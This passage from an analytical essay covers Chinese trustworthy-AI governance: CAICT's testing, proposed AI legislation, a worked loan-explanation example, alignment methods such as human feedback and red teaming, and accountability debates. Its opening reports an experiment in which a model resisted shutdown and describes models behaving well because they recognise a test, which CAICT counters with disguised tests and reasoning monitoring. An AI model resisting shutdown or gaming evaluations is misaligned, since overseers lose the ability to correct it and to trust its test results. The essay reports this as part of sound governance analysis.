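CAICT also has more concerns than it did in 2021. In its tests, language models gave false or unfounded output more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30% of the time. CAICT cites an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and it discusses people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The white paper's tests of robustness and fairness weren't designed for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test, so CAICT adds disguised tests and monitoring of models' written reasoning.

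The testing has grown. CAICT and more than 30 other organisations run the AI Safety Benchmark, which has over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack. A test set for models that write code has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. These numbers measure how much the benchmark covers, but not how well it predicts harm in use. CAICT acknowledges that the industry hasn't agreed on methods or measures, and that results from different testers are hard to compare.

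Companies can also sign a set of AI safety commitments, which CAICT drafted through an industry alliance in December 2024. Twenty-two had signed by the time of the report, and in July 2025 eighteen of them disclosed 43 practices in areas such as safety teams and emergency procedures. CAICT recommends testing to verify such disclosures. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for helping with the report, so its favourable examples of their work aren't independent assessments.

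CAICT finds that large companies often assign AI safety to one business department, even though the systems involve IT, research and legal staff across the whole group. A small department can't easily make the others change their plans, however good the company's principles are.

### Public trust and a Chinese AI law

Hu and colleagues' finding that industry practice had not markedly raised public trust is weak evidence that the frameworks failed, because their abstract presents it as a premise and gives no survey figures. Besides explainability, they want a state-led governance system and efforts to teach people when trust is warranted. Tencent's current promise to guide users' expectations has a similar aim to those teaching efforts, though a company has an interest in expectations that favour its products.

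Wang Yi would write trustworthiness into the purpose clause of a dedicated AI law instead of relying on companies. The law would sort systems into high, medium and low risk, then adjust the rules to the setting. High-risk algorithms would have to be filed with a regulator that examines their fairness, safety and explainability, while ordinary ones would be filed after launch and face continued monitoring.

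Several of the proposals would protect individuals more than the voluntary frameworks do. Explanations would have to be understandable to the person affected and linked to a way of contesting the result, particularly when a public authority uses AI to decide. Special arbitration bodies would include technical experts, because ordinary claimants struggle to prove that an algorithm was defective. Once a system was operating in public, its provider would mostly face strict liability, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove fault. This would address the gap left by "human takes responsibility for AI".

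A less convincing proposal is to make user trust part of the regulator's assessment. Officials would measure trust through surveys, outside evaluations and complaints, and supervise companies with high scores more lightly. Wang Yi argues that people may reject a technically safe system if they can't see how it reaches decisions or get help when it fails. But under this proposal, a company with a popular brand could earn lighter supervision through advertising. Complaints and independent tests seem useful for deciding where to inspect. It would be safer to use survey scores to measure whether the public understands the rules than to justify relaxing them.

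Wang Yi also wants regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision and more flexible rules, and cites Cao's 2023 article "迈向可信AI" in support.

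## How Cao would put robustness, transparency and accountability into practice

On 21 January 2022, Tencent published what it called China's first report on explainable AI. Tencent Research Institute's announcement, *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), describes the report as covering the ideas and practice of opening the "algorithmic black box". The announcement names no author, so Cao's part in the report is unknown.

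His own involvement is clearer at the March 2022 forum, six weeks later. The round table he chaired covered explainable AI and the law, why trustworthy AI matters, and how to achieve explainability and fairness, according to Jiqizhixin. Tencent's AI lab was also recruiting for a "trustworthy AI technology centre", with openings in fairness, explainability and robust optimisation, so the company was paying for engineering as well as legal research.

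The main legal requirement, Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, was new, having taken effect in November 2021. It requires companies to make automated decisions based on personal data transparent. When such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation. This largely settles who is entitled to an explanation, but not how detailed it must be. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"), complains that Article 24 is too general and leaves key questions open.

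An points out that engineers can provide transparency in different ways. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, while others need a separate explanation afterwards. An explanation can also focus on the model, which suits an engineer, or on the user. An would therefore combine soft and hard rules instead of setting one standard for everything. An also argues that transparency has value in itself, because it checks the power of algorithms and respects people's dignity. On that view, someone a bank turns down has a claim to reasons even if they won't change the result.

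### A refused loan

In an example with invented figures, a bank starts every applicant at 40 points and approves scores of 60 or more. It adds 5 points for each year of credit history and 2 for each 1,000 yuan of monthly income, and subtracts 10 for each payment missed in the past two years. An applicant with two years of history, two missed payments and an income of 12,000 yuan scores 40 + 10 − 20 + 24 = 54, so the bank refuses the loan.

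To say how much each input contributed, the bank has to compare the applicant with someone. The table uses a typical approved customer.

| Input | Applicant | Typical approved customer | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 2 years: 10 points | 6 years: 30 points | −20 |
| Missed payments | 2: −20 points | None: 0 points | −20 |
| Monthly income | 12,000 yuan: 24 points | 10,000 yuan: 20 points | +4 |
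| Total, with the 40 starting points | 54 | 90 | −36 |

On this comparison, the short history and the missed payments lowered the score equally. The bank could instead compare the applicant with the average applicant, who might have three years of history, one missed payment and 9,000 yuan a month. Then the missed payments lower the score by 10 points and the short history by only 5. Both explanations are correct, so a rule that requires banks to state each input's contribution should also specify the comparison.

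The applicant probably cares more about what would reverse the decision. They are 6 points short of the 60 they need. An extra 3,000 yuan a month or another 1.2 years of credit history would bring them to exactly 60, and one fewer missed payment would bring them to 64. Removing a missed payment is the smallest change in practice. If the bank recorded one by mistake, correcting it reverses the refusal. If the record is right and the older missed payment was 20 months ago, the applicant can wait four months until it no longer counts.

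This is about as good as an explanation gets, but it doesn't show that 5 points a year is a sensible weight. At the 2022 forum, the Tsinghua computer scientist Cui Peng spoke about "stable learning", which uses methods for finding causes to keep predictions accurate in new conditions. In the abstract, Cui explains that the model with the best results on its training data often relies on subtle statistical relationships, which can fail when new data differ. Suppose the bank set its weights using salaried customers, among whom a long credit history usually went with a steady job. The same weight might predict little about delivery riders, even though they would still get a clear explanation when the bank refused them.

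The explanation can also make the score less robust. Once applicants know that 3,000 yuan would be enough, some may ask a friend to pay that amount into their account each month while the bank is checking.

An explanation can also fail when the bank changes its software. The applicant who waits four months may find that the pass mark is now 70. In *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, a paper on explainability risks in digital finance, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) list model updates among the reasons that explanations fail.

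Liability is just as unsettled. Suppose the second missed payment belonged to another person with the same name, and the applicant lost the deposit on a flat because of the refusal. The explanation helps the applicant find the mistake, but it doesn't determine whether the credit agency that supplied the record, the company that wrote the matching software or the bank should compensate them for the deposit.

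### From ChatGPT to value alignment

Cao's article on ChatGPT-type systems, "迈向可信AI", appeared in 2023 in the journal of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. Another scholar, Wang Yi, cites it in connection with regulatory sandboxes, but that citation is weak evidence for the details of Cao's argument.

The essay on value alignment that Cao wrote with Jason Si is a better guide to specific measures. It appeared in the chapter on company perspectives in WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024). The report's biographical note lists Cao as a member of China's national AI standardisation group, which may have given him a way to get such measures into standards.

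Si and Cao begin with problems that a simple loan score doesn't have. A large language model can make up facts, people can use it for purposes its developer never intended, and it may develop "emergent risks". It also has no short list of weights that a company could print in a letter. Si and Cao hope value alignment will make "human-AI collaboration processes" safe and trustworthy.

The first method they describe is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

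1. A developer trains an initial model.
2. Human trainers judge whether its answers are appropriate.
3. The developer uses their judgements to build a reward signal and trains the model further, so that it gives more of the kinds of answer that the trainers preferred.
4. The developer repeats the process.

If someone asks a chatbot how to hide a debt from a bank, for instance, the trainers might prefer an answer in which it refuses and suggests asking for a repayment plan. After training on enough of these judgements, the model should respond sensibly to similar requests that no trainer has seen.

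Si and Cao credit the method with better performance, less bias and less harmful content. They also note that human judgement is hard to scale up, that the results depend on the trainers' preferences, and that nobody can be sure the model will stay aligned in the long term. To address the problem of scale, they point to work that uses other AI models to help the trainers or to judge answers directly. This saves labour, but a model that judges answers may share the faults of the one it supervises, so someone has to check that model too.

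They don't say who should choose the trainers or write their instructions. In the same collection, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu writes that developers often outsource this kind of work to cheaper labour markets, without guidance from ethicists or the public. Liu proposes an open platform that would poll the public on a range of issues and use the results in training. This would bring in a wider range of opinions, but a majority can also be prejudiced, and a poll wouldn't show which answers to exclude.

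Si and Cao add three other approaches:

- **Training data:** Developers can record where their data lack diversity, filter out harmful biases and create special datasets for alignment. If a chatbot's medical data come mostly from city hospitals, the developer would record the gap and look for rural cases.
- **Interpretability:** Researchers should learn more about how large models reach their decisions.
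- **Red teaming:** Testers deliberately ask dangerous or misleading questions to find false information, discrimination and security problems, which the developer then tries to fix.

These methods extend trustworthy AI to the question of what a system should refuse to do, which hardly arises for a loan-scoring system. A language model that reliably gives accurate instructions for making a poison is robust in the ordinary sense, but it isn't fit to offer to the public.

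The purpose of explanation also differs. Article 24 is meant to give the person affected by a decision reasons for it, whereas Si and Cao want interpretability because developers need to understand a model to align it. An engineer could learn a lot about how a model works internally and still be unable to tell a particular customer why it gave bad advice.

### Measures and outside checks

Cao hardly discusses accountability in the essay and mentions no regulator, complaints procedure or liability rule. The essay is only about two pages long, so the omission doesn't show that Cao thinks accountability unimportant. But in the same chapter, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, an American AI company, did include a commitment that outsiders could hold a company to. He wrote that Anthropic would pause scaling a model, or withhold it, if it couldn't reduce significant risks. Anthropic dropped its unilateral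 commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Publishing the commitment let people see that the company had changed its policy, but didn't give them the power to stop the change.

Si and Cao don't explain how an outsider could verify that a developer has taken the measures they propose. The last column of the table lists some possible ways.

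| Property | Measure | Who carries it out | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Red teaming, followed by repairs | The developer | Another team repeats a sample of the attacks and compares its success rate with the developer's |
| Transparency | Records of gaps in the training data; research on how models reach decisions | The developer and research institutes | A tester changes the factor that an explanation gives as decisive and sees whether the output changes |
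| Accountability | None in the essay; Article 24 provides a right to an explanation | The company that makes the decision | A customer asks for an explanation and sees whether a named office replies and can correct errors |

The checks on robustness and transparency require access to the system, which a company can refuse. Ordinary customers can carry out the check on accountability, but it would reveal little about the model's quality.

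### Jiang's case against more principles

Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that the world has agreed on many AI principles but has seen few results from them. In *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), Jiang (2025) cites a review of 200 sets of guidelines and recommendations, and observes that most repeat the same ideas, such as safety, transparency and human control. Regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people who work with them, and companies have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it. Technology also changes faster than governments can make rules.

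This objection is stronger against lists of principles than against Si and Cao's essay, which describes methods that developers were already using. Jiang even treats companies' alignment work as part of the solution. Jiang proposes "distributed governance", in which groups of companies, users and technical bodies agree on rules among themselves and use technical tools to verify compliance. The state would still punish serious abuse and take stricter precautions in high-risk fields such as finance and the military.

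One of Jiang's examples involves Tencent itself. In early 2025, the terms for its chatbot Yuanbao gave the company permanent, irrevocable and free rights to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March. It first removed "permanent" and "irrevocable", then turned off by default the use of people's content to improve its products, and finally apologised. Jiang notes that the government said nothing throughout.

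The case is good evidence that concern about reputation can make a company change its behaviour quickly. But the conditions were unusually favourable, since anyone could read the terms and switch to another chatbot within minutes. Loan applicants usually can't read the bank's weights, and they don't choose its software. If the weights are unfair to delivery riders, each rider sees only their own refusal, so there may never be a protest.

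Jiang partly accepts this point, because distributed governance depends on openness that companies may not offer voluntarily. Jiang would therefore require transparency and let public authorities or designated researchers obtain data from platforms. Si and Cao's proposals need this addition because the public has no reason to rely on red teaming if the results are kept secret, even though the developer can still learn from it.

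Open tests would help as well. Jiang mentions OpenCompass, an evaluation system led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers more than 50 datasets, and others can reproduce its results. Tencent and other companies use it to improve their models. Such tests are better for comparing general abilities than for checking whether one bank's product treats its customers fairly.

Jiang also doubts that anyone can fully remove the opacity of large models, and would aim to limit the harm it causes. This is a problem for Si and Cao, who say that alignment requires a better understanding of how models make decisions. Based on their essay, they could reply that interpretability is one of several methods they list, and that a developer can make progress on the others (human feedback, data work and red teaming) while interpretability research continues.

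Jiang's argument about the slowness of governments is less convincing for China than for the EU. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though that doesn't show whether they work well.

### Reliance and responsibility

Wang and Liu argue that trust in AI is only functional reliance. If they are right, alignment training alone can make a model more reliable but can't give it the goodwill that the philosopher Annette Baier says real trust requires.

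Human feedback might even add to the false sense of security that Wang and Liu blame partly on friendly voices and sympathetic replies. If trainers give higher marks to warm and confident answers, the model will become warmer and more confident, whether or not it becomes more accurate. Si and Cao recognise that trainers' preferences affect the results, but they don't discuss this effect on users.

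One of Wang and Liu's two conditions for meaningful human control is that a system respond to moral reasons. Si and Cao come close to meeting it, because Wang and Liu count value alignment techniques among the ways to achieve this. They would also have designers specify when a system ought not to operate, even if it technically could. For example, a bank might bar its chatbot from advising customers who say they are in crisis and pass them to a person instead.

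The essay largely omits the other condition, traceability to responsible people. At least one of those people must have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system, but Wang and Liu don't ask for a full technical explanation of a deep neural network. They propose version labels for models and data, logs of how the system ran, and records of the circumstances of each output. In the loan case, those records could show which version scored the applicant, where the second missed payment came from and who set the pass mark at 60.

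Wang and Liu also want responsibility to match what people can control. If a branch employee can only press "confirm", it would be unfair to blame that employee for the weights. The bank should either give the employee the training and authority to overrule the score or place responsibility with whoever has both.

Cao and Si want to make the collaboration between people and AI trustworthy, an aim that doesn't depend on software having goodwill. Their methods involve many human decisions that a company could record, such as what instructions it gave the trainers, which data it removed and which red-team findings it left unfixed at launch. Wang and Liu ask for such records, which they call a "forward link" from human values to a system's later behaviour. But Cao and Si don't ask companies to keep these records or to name the people responsible.

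The Fudan report of July 2026 calls for stored logs, but Cao was only an adviser on it. Even a perfect log would only prove to the loan applicant that the credit agency had sent the wrong record. A court, or a law with clear liability rules, would still have to make someone pay for the lost deposit.
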